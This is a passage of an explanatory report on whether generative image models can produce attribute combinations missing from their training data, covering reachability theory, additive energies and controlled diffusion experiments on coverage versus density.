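# Predicting Which Unseen Attribute Combinations a Generative Model Can Produce

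## What is an unseen combination, and what would it mean to predict one?

Generative image models learn from a collection of pictures to make new ones, usually in response to a label or a written request. Many users request things that never appeared together in that collection. For example, a user may ask for a blue circle from a model trained on red circles, red squares and blue squares. Researchers call success on such requests compositional generalization. Models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, and how well anyone can predict the outcome from the training data is an open question.

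A small grid makes the terms exact. Suppose a training set shows single objects in three shapes and three colours, but lacks three of the nine pairings:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Circle** | 100 images | none | 100 images |
| **Square** | 100 images | 100 images | none |
| **Triangle** | none | 100 images | 100 images |

Shape and colour are attributes, meaning properties that can vary, and "red" is a value of colour. A combination has one value for each attribute under study, so each cell of the grid is a combination. The blue circle is an unseen combination because no training image shows one, though other blue objects and other circles do appear. Coverage is the share of cells that have training images, here six of nine, or 67%. Density is the number of images per filled cell, here 100. Putting the same 600 images in three cells, with 200 in each, would halve the coverage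 and double the density. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) uses a larger grid, with ten handwritten digits, four digit colours and four background colours, for a total of 160 combinations, of which 120 appear in training.

Whether a combination is unseen depends on which attributes one lists. If the list includes exact position and lighting, nearly every new picture is an unseen combination, so studies fix a short list and let everything else vary. With real photographs, it is still hard to establish that a combination is absent from the training data. Vedantam, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Models of Visually Grounded Imagination*, wanted to generate pictures of bald women using models trained without any, and found nine training photographs with exactly that label, all of which turned out to be mislabelled.

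### Four test cases

Size and position vary along a scale, unlike shape and colour, so a request can also fall outside the range seen in training. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on computer-drawn shapes and sorted test requests by whether they fell within that range. In one of their grids, the training circles had radii of 6 to 14 pixels and sat no more than 7 pixels to the right of centre. Training included no circles with radii of 16 or 18 pixels, and none positioned 14 pixels to the right. When training covered 75% of the pairs inside those limits, the results were as follows.

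| Test case | Example | Position correct | Size correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen combination | a radius and position that occurred together | 99.9% (average of both) | |
| Unseen combination of seen values | both familiar, never together | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| One value out of range: size | radius 18, at the centre | 100.0% | 21.8% |
| One value out of range: position | radius 10, far right | 3.7% | 8.9% |
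| Both values out of range | radius 18, far right | 1.1% | 2.8% |

Only an unseen combination of seen values tests recombination, because the model has had examples of everything except the pairing. A radius of 18 tests extrapolation, since the model has no example of that value. If it fails, an evaluator learns little about whether it can combine known values. A pooled score would hide this difference. It would also hide that size accuracy collapsed when the requested position was outside the training range, even though the requested sizes were ordinary.

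Sethi and colleagues kept the cases apart by making sure that every value appeared in at least one training combination, adding a cell wherever the random draw had missed a value. These additions raise the coverage of their smallest grid, shape by count, from a nominal 25% to 50%. With three or more attributes, an unseen combination can also differ from its nearest seen neighbour in more than one attribute. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) call this gap concept distance in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*.

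### Why training data cannot fill the grid

If n attributes have k₁, k₂, … kₙ possible values, there are k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ combinations. The full value lists in Sethi and colleagues' test bed contain 16 radii, 1,024 positions, 271 angles, six counts, four shapes and eight colours. These give about 850 million combinations, though some make no sense because rotating a plain circle doesn't change how it looks. LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, has fewer than half as many images, and they cover a much wider range of subjects.

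In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) made a grid of nouns and adjectives and marked which pairs occur together in LAION-400M. Most cells were empty, even for common words. Plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" occur rarely or never. They conclude that most combinations will stay underrepresented however large a dataset grows.

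The matrix probably overstates the gap somewhat because it counts words in captions, and a photograph of a doll's chair shows a tiny seat whatever the caption calls it. Some other pairings in the example, such as electric cheese, would be rare in any collection. Even allowing for both points, a collection can't be expected to cover every combination. The same problem appears on a smaller scale with faces. Fourteen yes-or-no facial attributes allow 16,384 combinations, and the face benchmark in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* uses 74 that occur in its photographs.

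### How a conditional diffusion model makes an image

Most of the recent controlled studies use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. In training, the procedure takes an image x₀, picks a random step t (out of 1,000 in Sethi and colleagues' set-up) and mixes in random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises, so at late steps almost nothing of the image survives. A neural network ε_θ receives the noisy image, the step number and a condition c, which describes what the picture shows. Its task is to predict the noise, and training reduces the squared error

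‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

over many images and steps. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise, subtracts a little of the noise that the network predicts, usually adds a smaller dose of fresh noise, and repeats. Sethi and colleagues use 250 such steps. As Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, explain, the prediction amounts to an estimate of the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. Through the condition, the direction becomes "more probable as a picture of a blue circle". Many systems strengthen this effect with guidance: they run the network once with the condition and once without, and exaggerate the difference between the two predictions.

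Recombination depends on how the network uses the condition. In Sethi and colleagues' models, each shape and each colour has its own learned list of 384 numbers, which the network processes together with the patches of the image. A request for a blue circle supplies the lists for "blue" and "circle". Training has shaped both lists, but the network has never received them together, and the training error does not measure how it handles the pair. The network may use each list as it did elsewhere and draw a blue circle, or it may have tied circles to the colours they appeared with in training and draw a red one. A colour absent from training is a different case, because its list would still hold the random numbers it started with.

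Whether a model produces an unseen combination can depend entirely on how the combination is labelled. Georgopoulos, Chrysos and colleagues (2020), in *Multilinear Latent Conditioning for Generating Unseen Attribute Combinations*, removed orange 2s from a set of coloured digits and found that a standard conditional variational autoencoder (VAE), an older kind of generator that decodes images from a compact code, could not draw them. The VAE received one label per combination, so "orange 2" was a label it had never trained on, with no link to "orange" or to "2". Its failure is therefore weak evidence about VAEs in general.

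Text adds a further step, because a separate language model first turns the words into numbers. If those numbers don't distinguish two concepts, the image network cannot separate them. For this reason, Okawa and colleagues gave their model short codes instead of text, such as 000 for a large red circle and 010 for a large blue one. When a commercial text-to-image system gets a combination wrong, an observer often cannot tell whether it misinterpreted the request or was unable to draw it.

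### Scoring the pictures

Controlled studies check each attribute separately and then combine the results into joint accuracy, the share of generated images in which every requested value is correct.

Sethi and colleagues score images by rule. For colour, a program averages the object's pixels and picks the nearest of the eight palette colours. For shape, it compares the object with templates. A position passes if it is off by no more than 2 pixels, and a count must match exactly. They also ran the rules on correctly drawn images, which all passed. Such rules can still misjudge an image. For example, if two neighbouring squares touch and merge into one blob, the image fails on shape even when a person would recognise both squares.

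Other studies train classifiers to check the pictures, and the meaning of a score depends on how it is averaged and how accurate the classifier is. Vedantam and colleagues report "correctness", the average share of attributes that are right. With four attributes, an average of 75% could mean that three pictures in four are perfect and the rest are wrong in everything, for a joint accuracy of 75%, or that every picture has exactly one wrong attribute, for a joint accuracy of zero. Their classifier was right on about 91% of digits, 91% of sizes, 92% of orientations and all locations, so even a flawless generator would have scored a joint accuracy of only about 76% if the classifier's errors on different attributes were independent.

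Okawa and colleagues trained one simple classifier for each of the three attributes and multiplied the probabilities that the classifiers gave to the requested values. The product is a graded version of joint accuracy, and guessing between two values of each attribute would score 0.5³, or 12.5%. Okawa and colleagues trained the classifiers on the diffusion model's own training data, and a classifier trained without blue circles may misclassify them. In one test by Uselis and colleagues, who study classifiers rather than generators, accuracy at recognising digits fell by around 78% on unseen combinations. Classifiers trained on the whole grid of combinations, or rules that need no training, are safer.

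### Early tests

People tried odd requests on image generators well before diffusion models became dominant. *Generating Images from Captions with Attention* (2015) shows images generated from captions such as "A stop sign is flying in blue skies" by a model trained on everyday photographs. In 2017, Vedantam and colleagues ran a proper held-out test, using 240 combinations of digit, location, orientation and size and keeping some out of training. The two better of their three methods dropped from 82% and 85% correctness on seen combinations to 76% and 77% on unseen ones. The weakest method hardly changed, at 67% and 69%, so a small gap between seen and unseen combinations doesn't show that a method performs well.

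In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) asked whether a model trained on red spheres, yellow spheres and red cubes will produce yellow cubes. The question is still posed this way. Their models could not be asked for a specific combination, so the researchers counted which combinations appeared in the output. The models mostly reproduced the training combinations when there were about 20 of them, but new combinations appeared when there were about 80.

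Unseen combinations drew public attention in January 2021 with DALL·E, a text-to-image model that built pictures piece by piece and did not use diffusion. The Next Web's *Here's how OpenAI's magical DALL-E image generator works* (2021) quoted its well-known caption, "an armchair in the shape of an avocado". OpenAI's announcement, *DALL·E* (2021), described such objects as unlikely to exist in the real world. This is a weaker claim than that no training image showed one, which outsiders could not check. The announcement also displayed only the best 32 of 512 attempts per caption, as ranked by a second model. "Can produce" may mean once in several hundred attempts or nearly every time, and the avocado chairs were evidence only for the first meaning.

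The controlled diffusion studies from 2023 onwards removed the doubt about the training data, but they used very simple pictures. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) argues that the early successes came from single objects with continuously varying attributes, a design that covers the grid of attribute combinations far more densely than real data would.

### What counts as a forecast

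Okawa and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public text-to-image model, could recolour lizards and goldfish but had trouble with pandas, often changing the background or the lighting instead. They suggest that the model had probably not been trained on pandas in other colours. This is plausible, but they offered it after looking at the pictures, when an explanation can be made to fit almost any outcome. A way to predict such failures in advance is still missing.

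A forecast is a probability that the model will succeed on a named combination, stated before the model has generated any images of it and then scored against the results. The forecaster may use the training data, the model's internal workings and its record on other combinations. Success must also be defined beforehand, and the natural measure is joint accuracy over a fixed number of images.

Suppose a forecaster gives the blue circle a probability of 0.8, and 17 of 20 generated images are correct. The Brier score, a common penalty, averages the squared gap between the probability and each outcome, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Here it is 0.13, where 0 is perfect and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. This result may not reflect much skill. If the unseen cells of the grid succeed 85% of the time on average, someone who knows nothing about blue circles can do about as well by writing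 0.85 in every cell. A useful forecaster has to score better than that constant forecast by identifying which cells will fail.

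## Which unseen combinations are reachable in principle?

To beat the constant forecast, a forecaster needs a reason to expect one empty cell of the grid to succeed and another to fail. There is a mathematical reason, but it depends on strong assumptions. If each attribute contributes separately to the image, the training combinations determine what some unseen combinations must look like and leave others completely undetermined. An unseen combination is reachable if the training combinations determine what it must look like. Reachability describes a perfectly trained model of the right kind, so it doesn't give the probability that a real model will succeed.

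### Additive energies

A conditional generator tries to learn p(x|z), the probability of each image x given the combination z. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, assume that this probability has the form

p(x|z) = exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − E₂(x, z₂) − … − Eₘ(x, zₘ)) / Z(z)

or, in short, p(x|z) ∝ exp(−Σ Eᵢ(x, zᵢ)). For a blue circle, z₁ is "circle" and z₂ is "blue". Each E is an energy, a number that is low when the image suits the value and high when it doesn't. E₁(x, circle) is low for pictures of circles and E₂(x, blue) is low for pictures of blue things. An image is probable only if the sum is low, which means that it has to suit both values. Z(z), the partition function, is the total of the numerator over all possible images, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

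The assumption is that no term depends on both shape and colour, so the same function E₁(x, circle) must be used for red, blue and green circles. The energies can otherwise be arbitrarily complicated.

Mahajan and colleagues illustrate the idea with points in a plane instead of images. One attribute sets the horizontal position and the other the vertical, which gives four round clouds of points centred at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). They trained a classifier with additive energies on the first three clouds, and its boundaries were also correct around the fourth. An ordinary classifier trained on the same three clouds misclassified points from the fourth.

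### The discrete affine hull

To work out which combinations the training data settle, Mahajan and colleagues write each combination as a list of zeros and ones with one slot per value, known as a one-hot encoding. With the slots in the order circle, square, triangle, then red, blue, green, a red circle is (1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0). The discrete affine hull of the seen combinations contains every combination whose list is a weighted sum of the seen lists, with weights that add to one. Weights may be negative. If training includes red circles, red squares and green squares, then green circles are in the hull:

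| Combination | Weight | Encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | +1 | (1, 0, 0 \| 1, 0, 0) |
| Red square | −1 | (0, 1, 0 \| 1, 0, 0) |
| Green square | +1 | (0, 1, 0 \| 0, 0, 1) |
| Sum: green circle | 1 | (1, 0, 0 \| 0, 0, 1) |

They prove that if the true and learned distributions both have additive energies, and the learned densities match the true ones for every seen combination, then the densities also match for every combination in the hull.

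The proof takes only a few lines in the case of the green circle. Write Ê for the learned energies. If the learned density of red circles equals the true one, taking logarithms gives

Ê₁(x, circle) + Ê₂(x, red) = E₁(x, circle) + E₂(x, red) + C(red circle)

The constant C appears because the two partition functions may differ, and it is the same for every image x. Red squares and green squares have equations of the same kind. Now add the equation for red circles, subtract the one for red squares and add the one for green squares. The terms for "red" and "square" cancel on both sides, which leaves

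Ê₁(x, circle) + Ê₂(x, green) = E₁(x, circle) + E₂(x, green) + C

where C combines the three constants. It still doesn't depend on the image, so it multiplies all the probabilities by the same factor, and dividing by the partition function removes it. The learned density of green circles is therefore the true one. The general proof repeats these steps with whatever weights the hull provides.

The individual energies don't have to be correct. Subtracting the same amount from every shape's energy and adding it to every colour's leaves each sum unchanged. This freedom is harmless inside the hull but causes errors outside it.

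### Joining shapes to colours

With two attributes, such as shape and colour, we can use a graph instead of the algebra. The graph has a dot for each shape and each colour, and a line joins a shape to a colour if training includes that pair. An unseen pair is reachable exactly when a path connects its shape and colour.

The path circle, red, square, green shows why a path is enough. Its three lines are the pairs red circle, red square and green square. Adding the first, subtracting the second and adding the third cancels red and square, leaving circle and green. Alternating weights of 1 and −1 work for longer paths too. A path from a shape to a colour always has an odd number of lines, so these weights add to one.

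If no path exists, the unseen pair's colour is outside the group of values connected to its shape. Each seen pair has either both of its values in this group or neither, so in any weighted sum of seen pairs, the total weight on the group's shapes equals the total weight on its colours. The unseen pair has a weight of one on the group's shapes and zero on its colours, so no choice of weights can produce it.

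Mahajan and colleagues draw a slightly different graph, with a dot for each seen pair and a line between pairs that share a value, but it yields the same groups. They also note that in 2022 Dong and Ma used a graph that joins the values themselves, for functions that add up one number per value.

Take a training set with only red circles, red squares, green squares and blue triangles:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
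|---|---|---|---|
| **Circle** | seen | not reachable | reachable |
| **Square** | seen | not reachable | seen |
| **Triangle** | not reachable | seen | not reachable |

Circle, square, red and green form one group, while triangle and blue form another. The green circle is reachable because both of its values are in the first group. The red triangle, green triangle, blue circle and blue square are unreachable because each combines values from both groups. Adding red triangles to the training set joins the groups, and all nine combinations become either seen or reachable. The blue circle, for example, is now the red circle minus the red triangle plus the blue triangle.

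Joining n₁ shapes and n₂ colours into a single group takes at least n₁ + n₂ − 1 lines, since each line can merge at most two groups. A 3×3 grid therefore needs at least five of its nine pairs, and a 10×10 grid needs at least 19 of its 100.

Of the 126 ways to choose five cells from nine, only the 81 that connect everything suffice. The other 45 all contain a full 2×2 block, such as red and green circles together with red and green squares. Any three cells of the block determine the fourth, so one of the five pairs adds nothing, and at least one combination in the grid is unreachable. Two training sets that both cover 56% of the grid can therefore differ in which combinations they determine. The grid at the start of the previous section, with six cells filled, connects everything, and its blue circle is reachable through the red circle, the red square and the blue square.

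### Outside the hull

Mahajan and colleagues also prove that training guarantees nothing outside the hull. With the four seen pairs in the table, we can add any function a(x) of the image to the energy for "triangle" and subtract it from the energy for "blue", and the model will fit the training data exactly as well as before. The two changes cancel for blue triangles, and the other three seen pairs involve neither value. But the energy of a red triangle changes by a(x), which could be anything. In their proof, they choose the change so that every image becomes equally probable for the unseen pair, and the model would produce static. With another choice, the model would produce blue squares when asked for red triangles.

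More images of the same four pairs would not help, because the altered model fits them too. Adding a fifth pair helps with other pairs as well, because the same function a(x) raises the energies of red and green triangles and lowers those of blue circles and blue squares. Once training on red triangles determines a(x), the energies of the other three pairs are also determined.

A forecaster cannot use a perfect fit to the training data to predict whether a model will succeed on a cell outside the hull. The model may still succeed there if something other than the data pushes it towards the right answer.

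### More than two attributes

With three or more attributes, the drawing is no longer enough, and an evaluator has to solve for the weights directly, which need not be whole numbers. For example, three two-valued attributes can be written as three digits, and training might include 000, 011, 101 and 110. Every pair of these differs in two attributes, yet adding half of each of the last three and subtracting half of the first gives 111.

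The minimum number of combinations needed to determine a grid of m attributes with d values each is m(d − 1) + 1, so 55 well-chosen combinations could determine a grid of six attributes with ten values each, which has a million cells. Mahajan and colleagues show that if combinations enter the training set at random, 2cd(m + 1 + ln d) draws determine the entire grid with a probability of at least 1 − 1/c. For the million-cell grid, about 1,900 draws give at least a 90% chance. Real training sets are less helpful than random draws because common pairings crowd out rare ones, and the rare ones may be those that would connect separate groups.

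All of this assumes that the learned densities match the true ones exactly. In practice each is slightly off, and the errors carry over to the unseen combination with the same weights as the densities. If a green circle depends on three seen pairs, the errors in all three affect it. If training includes only 000, 100, 010 and 001, the weights for 111 are −2, 1, 1 and 1, so any error in the density for 000 counts double. Reachable combinations with long paths or large weights should therefore be harder to produce. This is an inference from the proof and would need testing, but it gives a forecaster a way to rank combinations that all pass the yes-or-no test.

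### Adding pictures and adding features

Other guarantees of this kind also rest on something that adds up. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, studied models in which the pictures themselves add. A decoder is the part of a model that turns a compact code into an image. An additive decoder makes one picture from each part of the code and sums them pixel by pixel:

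f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

An additive decoder suits a scene with two separate balls, where each part of the code describes one ball. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an additive decoder that reproduces all the training images also gives the correct image for every pairing of ball positions that each appeared in training, even if they never appeared together. They call this Cartesian-product extrapolation, after the mathematical name for the set of all pairings, but in this report's terms it is recombination.

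Unlike the energy model, the decoder needs no labels, so it requires extra conditions. One is that the positions in training must form a single connected region. If they formed two separate regions, the first part of the code could represent one ball in the first region and the other ball in the second. Another is that the decoder must not be too close to linear, because otherwise many different codes would explain the images equally well.

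To test the theory, Lachapelle and colleagues made 64×64-pixel images of two balls at varying heights and left out of training every image with both balls in the upper half. The additive decoder could generate images with both balls high, but a decoder without the additive structure could not. The researchers also scored how well the learned codes tracked the balls' true heights on the left-out images. Over ten runs each, the score averaged 89.5 out of 100 for the additive decoder and 73.7 for the other.

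Shape and colour don't add in this way. Suppose you start with a red circle on a black background, subtract a red square large enough to contain it, and add a blue square of the same size. Inside the circle, the reds cancel and leave blue, but the corners of the square are left with blue minus red. Additive energies avoid this problem because they add scores for the whole image instead of pixel values. Even scenes with separate objects stop being additive when one object hides part of another, and Lachapelle and colleagues left such images out of the two-ball data in which the balls could move in both directions. The theorem also doesn't ensure that every combination makes sense. For example, two solid balls can't be in the same spot at once, even if each has been there at a different time.

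Uselis and colleagues consider additivity in the features of a recognition network, which are the numbers it computes from an image. The features are linearly factored if, for example, those of a blue circle equal a vector for "blue" plus a vector for "circle". Uselis and colleagues prove that, with such features, two seen combinations per attribute value are enough to build a classifier that recognises all the others. With ten shapes and ten colours, 20 seen pairs would be enough to recognise the other 80.

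The proof uses n shapes and n colours. The first shape appears in colours 1 and 2, the second in colours 2 and 3, and so on, until the last shape appears in the last colour and colour 1. Averaging the features over the images of each pair gives one equation per pair, with the vectors for its shape and its colour as the unknowns. Solving the 2n equations gives all 2n vectors, which can then be added in new pairings. The proof is slightly wrong to treat the equations as independent, since adding half of them and subtracting the other half gives 0 = 0. The result still holds because the vectors are measured from the overall average, so those for each attribute sum to zero, which supplies the missing condition.

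How the seen combinations are arranged matters more than having two for each value. In the drawing of shapes and colours, they form a single ring through all the values, which uses one more line than the minimum needed to connect them. With four shapes and four colours, the first two shapes might instead appear only in the first two colours, and the last two shapes only in the last two. Every value would still have two combinations, but the guarantee would fail because the values would split into two unconnected groups.

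The theorem also requires the vectors to point in independent directions, which is impossible when there are too many values for the number of feature dimensions. To test whether networks have linearly factored features, Uselis and colleagues estimated the vectors in large pretrained networks from two combinations per value and used them to classify unseen pairs. On every dataset, the best network exceeded 90% accuracy for at least one attribute, but no network was perfect. Networks trained from scratch developed strongly linear features only at high coverage (discussed in the next section). Even with such features, a network that can recognise a blue circle may not be able to generate one.

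### Which assumptions real images break

Mahajan and colleagues likewise tested classifiers, because the partition function makes generators with additive energies hard to train. One test used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with blond hair and gender as the two attributes. They removed one of the four combinations at a time from training, which always leaves the missing one in the hull. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations fell from 89.0% with all four in training to an average of 81.8% with one removed. With a standard method that focuses on the groups with the largest errors but has no additive structure, it fell from 91.0% to 67.8%. The additive structure helped a good deal on real photographs, but accuracy would not have dropped at all if the guarantee had held exactly.

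The theorem's most demanding assumption for images is that the densities match for every possible image, including images that a seen combination would practically never produce. To determine what green circles look like, a model must assign each picture of a green circle exactly the right tiny probability as a picture of a "red circle". A folder of red circles contains no green ones from which to learn that probability. The example with four clouds of points avoids this problem because the clouds overlap, so every region contains some points from each. Diffusion models train on noisy images, whose distributions also overlap, and the later section on their internal workings covers how much that helps.

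The flexibility of the energies makes this worse, because an energy for "ripe" can contain one test for tomatoes, which turn red, and another for watermelons, which stay green. A model trained only on ripe watermelons, unripe watermelons and unripe tomatoes has no practical way to learn what colour a ripe tomato is, even though in theory the tiny probabilities that those combinations assign to pictures of red tomatoes would determine the tomato test. The guarantee is more believable for attributes such as the colour of a simple shape, where the same test plausibly works for every shape.

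The theory also assumes that every image is labeled with a correct value for each attribute. Web captions often leave values out, and a pair's line in the drawing is of little use if the model cannot identify that pair in the image.

### What a trained network does instead

A network may violate the assumptions even if the images satisfy all of them. It can learn something specific to a particular pair of shape and colour, which adds an energy term E₁₂(x, shape, colour). The training data contain no information about this term for an unseen pair, so the guarantee no longer holds, even inside the hull. Many models then fit the data equally well, and the result for the unseen pair depends on which of them training finds.

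Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, worked this out for kernel models. These keep a fixed internal representation of the input and learn only how to weight it, and they approximate some very wide neural networks. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many values they share, so a red circle resembles a blue circle exactly as much as it resembles a red square. They prove that the output for a training pair then has the form

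f = f₁(shape) + f₂(colour) + f₁₂(shape, colour)

whereas for an unseen pair only f₁ + f₂ remains, as no training example has given the last term a value. The model therefore behaves additively on new pairs without anyone having imposed it. The trouble is that f₁ and f₂ may be wrong.

One cause is what Lippl and Stachenfeld call a memorization leak. In their example, each of two items stands for a whole number from −4 to 4, and the model has to output the sum. Training includes only the 17 pairs that contain a zero. These connect all 18 values with the fewest possible pairs, so an additive rule would determine the other 64 sums exactly. The kernel model fits the 17 pairs perfectly but underestimates the other sums in proportion to their size. This happens because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, leads such models to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, and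 spreading the answer across several weights keeps that total small. Part of the answer to each training pair therefore ends up in the pair term, which doesn't help with new pairs.

Lippl and Stachenfeld derive the size of the effect. If training includes every pair with at least one item from a set of p values, the predicted sum is the true sum multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

provided that the numbers average zero, both overall and within that set. S measures how strongly the representation encodes each single item. At S = 0.5 it has no room for the pair as such, and m is 1. At S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is two-thirds, so the model would answer 4 where the correct sum is 6. With p = 4 it rises to eight-ninths. More rows and columns in the training grid thus reduce the leak, but they don't remove it.

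Deep image networks showed the same pattern. Lippl and Stachenfeld placed two pictures of handwritten digits or everyday objects side by side and trained networks to output the sum of the numbers assigned to them. The answers for unseen pairs shrank towards zero along a roughly straight line. Larger training sets reduced the shrinkage, as did moving the pictures further apart, which made the network encode them more separately.

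A second fault, shortcut bias, arises when one attribute happens to predict the answer in training. In another task, a context signal indicates which of two features decides the category. Leaving out a large block of combinations meant that the context alone predicted the category correctly for two-thirds of the training examples. Many kernel models then relied on the context, memorized the exceptions and got every unseen combination wrong, while others with a different internal representation got every one right. Deep networks did worse than chance on this version and better than chance when the missing block was smaller. A network can therefore learn the wrong rule even when its training set contains enough information to learn the right one.

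The models in these experiments predicted numbers and categories rather than generating images. By analogy, a leak in an image generator might make an unseen blue circle less blue than it should be, and a shortcut might make it red. The theory also describes deep networks only qualitatively, and Lippl and Stachenfeld note that other ways of learning could avoid the limits it predicts.

### The case for simplicity

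Diffusion models often recombine attributes correctly, even though they could fit the training data without doing so. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* that the correct model is usually the simplest one that fits the training data, and that training favours simple models.

In one experiment, researchers trained a diffusion model on 28×28-pixel images of circles with a light or dark background, a blue or red colour and a large or small size. Training covered four of the eight classes, with 50,000 images each: a base class and the three classes that differ from it in one attribute. The other four classes differ from the base in two or three attributes, and the model drew all of them correctly. With three two-valued attributes, it takes at least four combinations to determine the rest, and these four are enough, so the hull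 theorem would predict this success for a perfectly trained additive model. The experiment shows that an ordinary diffusion network, not constrained to be additive, can do the same. All eight combinations lie inside the hull, so the experiment doesn't test what happens outside it.

Ge and colleagues examined simplicity in a much smaller problem. They represented the eight classes as the corners of a cube and trained a small network on points near the four seen corners to return its input point. It also did this correctly near the unseen corners. They then trained about 110 more networks that behaved correctly at the seen corners but had mostly learned something else at the unseen ones, such as swapping one corner for another. The networks with wrong rules consistently had larger weights, measured by the sum of their squares. Some of this difference is expected, because these networks had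 to fit twice as many examples, half of which usually followed a deliberately odd rule. Ge and colleagues did not make this comparison in the diffusion model, so the result supports their explanation of the circles only indirectly.

Their theorems concern a procedure that minimizes the training error plus a penalty, λR(β), where β is the model's parameters and R measures complexity, for example as the sum of squared weights. If the correct model is simpler, by at least a fixed gap, than every other model that fits the training distribution, the excess error on unseen combinations falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. A smaller gap weakens the bound. If other models that fit the training distribution come arbitrarily close in simplicity, but those nearly as simple as the correct one also have nearly the same parameters, the error still falls, though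 more slowly.

The theorems assume that the correct model is the simplest. This assumption fails in Lippl and Stachenfeld's addition task, at least if simplicity is measured by small weights. In that task, the model with the smallest weights shrinks the sums, and the exact additive rule needs larger weights. A preference for small weights can therefore help or hurt, depending on how the network encodes the attributes and which shortcuts the training set offers. The connection test needs only a list of the seen pairs, but an evaluator must also examine the network to know whether it will use what those pairs determine.

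## How many combinations must a model see before it can make the rest?

By the connection test, the minimum number of pairs needed to determine a whole grid is the total number of values across the attributes minus one. Real networks usually need more, and how many more depends on the attributes. Two studies from 2026 measured this by training diffusion models from scratch on computer-drawn images with some combinations left out. Sethi and colleagues found that showing a model more combinations fixes most of its failures, but *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* calls the failure "a fundamental limitation of current diffusion models".

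### More combinations or more images

Sethi and colleagues built a test bed, the Visual Generative Lab, in which a program draws every training image, so they can vary coverage and density separately. Their main comparison used four shapes and eight colours, which make 32 pairs. Each model trained on 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images, spread evenly over 8, 16 or 24 of the pairs. A model with 15,000 images of 8 pairs saw each pair 1,875 times, while one with 5,000 images of 24 pairs saw each about 208 times.

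With the number of images fixed, joint accuracy on the unseen pairs rose as the training set covered more pairs, even though each seen pair then had fewer images. Adding images of the same pairs did not consistently improve accuracy. With 10,000 images and 24 seen pairs, the models drew all eight unseen pairs correctly every time.

The researchers then varied the number of shapes and colours while keeping the number of images at about 15,000. Accuracy on unseen pairs was about 40% when each shape appeared in two colours on average, between 59% and 100% when it appeared in four, and 100% when it appeared in six or more. The table also shows the minimum number of pairs that could connect all the values, which is not in their paper.

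| Shapes × colours | Training pairs | Minimum to connect all values | Colours per shape | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 8 | 8 | 11 | 2 | 38.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 16 | 15 | 2 | 42.0% |
| 4 × 16 | 16 | 19 | 4 | 59.1% |
| 4 × 8 | 16 | 11 | 4 | 89.6% |
| 8 × 16 | 32 | 23 | 4 | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | 32 | 15 | 4 | 100% |
| Six other settings | 24 to 96 | 11 to 23 | 6 to 12 | 100% |

Three of these settings have 16 training pairs and about the same number of images per pair, yet their accuracy ranges from 42.0% to 89.6%. The most accurate has five pairs more than the minimum. The 4 × 16 grid has three too few, and the 8 × 8 grid has one to spare, but in a random draw the spare pair will usually link values that are already connected. The connection test therefore explains some of the variation that the rule of thumb doesn't. But twelve settings are too few to settle on a formula. Sethi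 and colleagues report that the number of colours per shape explains 62% of the variation in accuracy, the total number of training pairs 60% and coverage 49%, and that they can't separate the effects of the first two.

The models also did better than the theory guarantees. In the 4 × 8 grid with eight training pairs, every colour had to appear at least once, so each appeared with exactly one shape. No path leads from a colour to any other shape, so none of the 24 unseen pairs is reachable. The same is true of the 4 × 16 grid with 16 training pairs. Random guessing would get about 3% and 2% of the unseen pairs right, but the models got 38.4% and 59.1%. Something other than the data must have helped, perhaps the preference for simple solutions that Ge and colleagues propose.

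In a separate experiment, one training set had 11 pairs, the minimum needed to connect all 12 values (four shapes and eight colours). Eight came from a random draw of 25% of the 32 possible pairs, and three were added to cover values the draw had missed. Eleven pairs connect all the values only if none is redundant, and Sethi and colleagues don't say whether these did. Counting the possible draws gives about a two-in-three chance that they did, and someone could check using the published scripts, which fix the random seed.

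With those 11 pairs and only about 3,400 images, the models got 93.2% of shapes and 94.5% of colours right on unseen pairs, so they got both right at least 87.7% of the time. That is more than twice the 38.4% that other models reached with eight pairs and 15,000 images. The two experiments also differed in image noise and length of training, so the three extra pairs may not explain the whole gap.

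Sethi and colleagues conclude that how many combinations a training set leaves out matters more than which ones. They base this on five random draws of 16 pairs from the 4 × 8 grid, four of which gave 100% accuracy and one 87.5%. But nearly every draw of 16 pairs that includes all 12 values also connects them, so the five training sets probably all determined the whole grid. A proper test would compare a connected set with an unconnected one of the same size.

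### Some attributes combine more easily than others

The researchers trained models on eight pairs of attributes at three levels of coverage. For unseen combinations, the table shows the percentage of generated images in which each attribute was correct, averaged over six training runs.

| First / second attribute | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position / colour | 99.5 / 97.4 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
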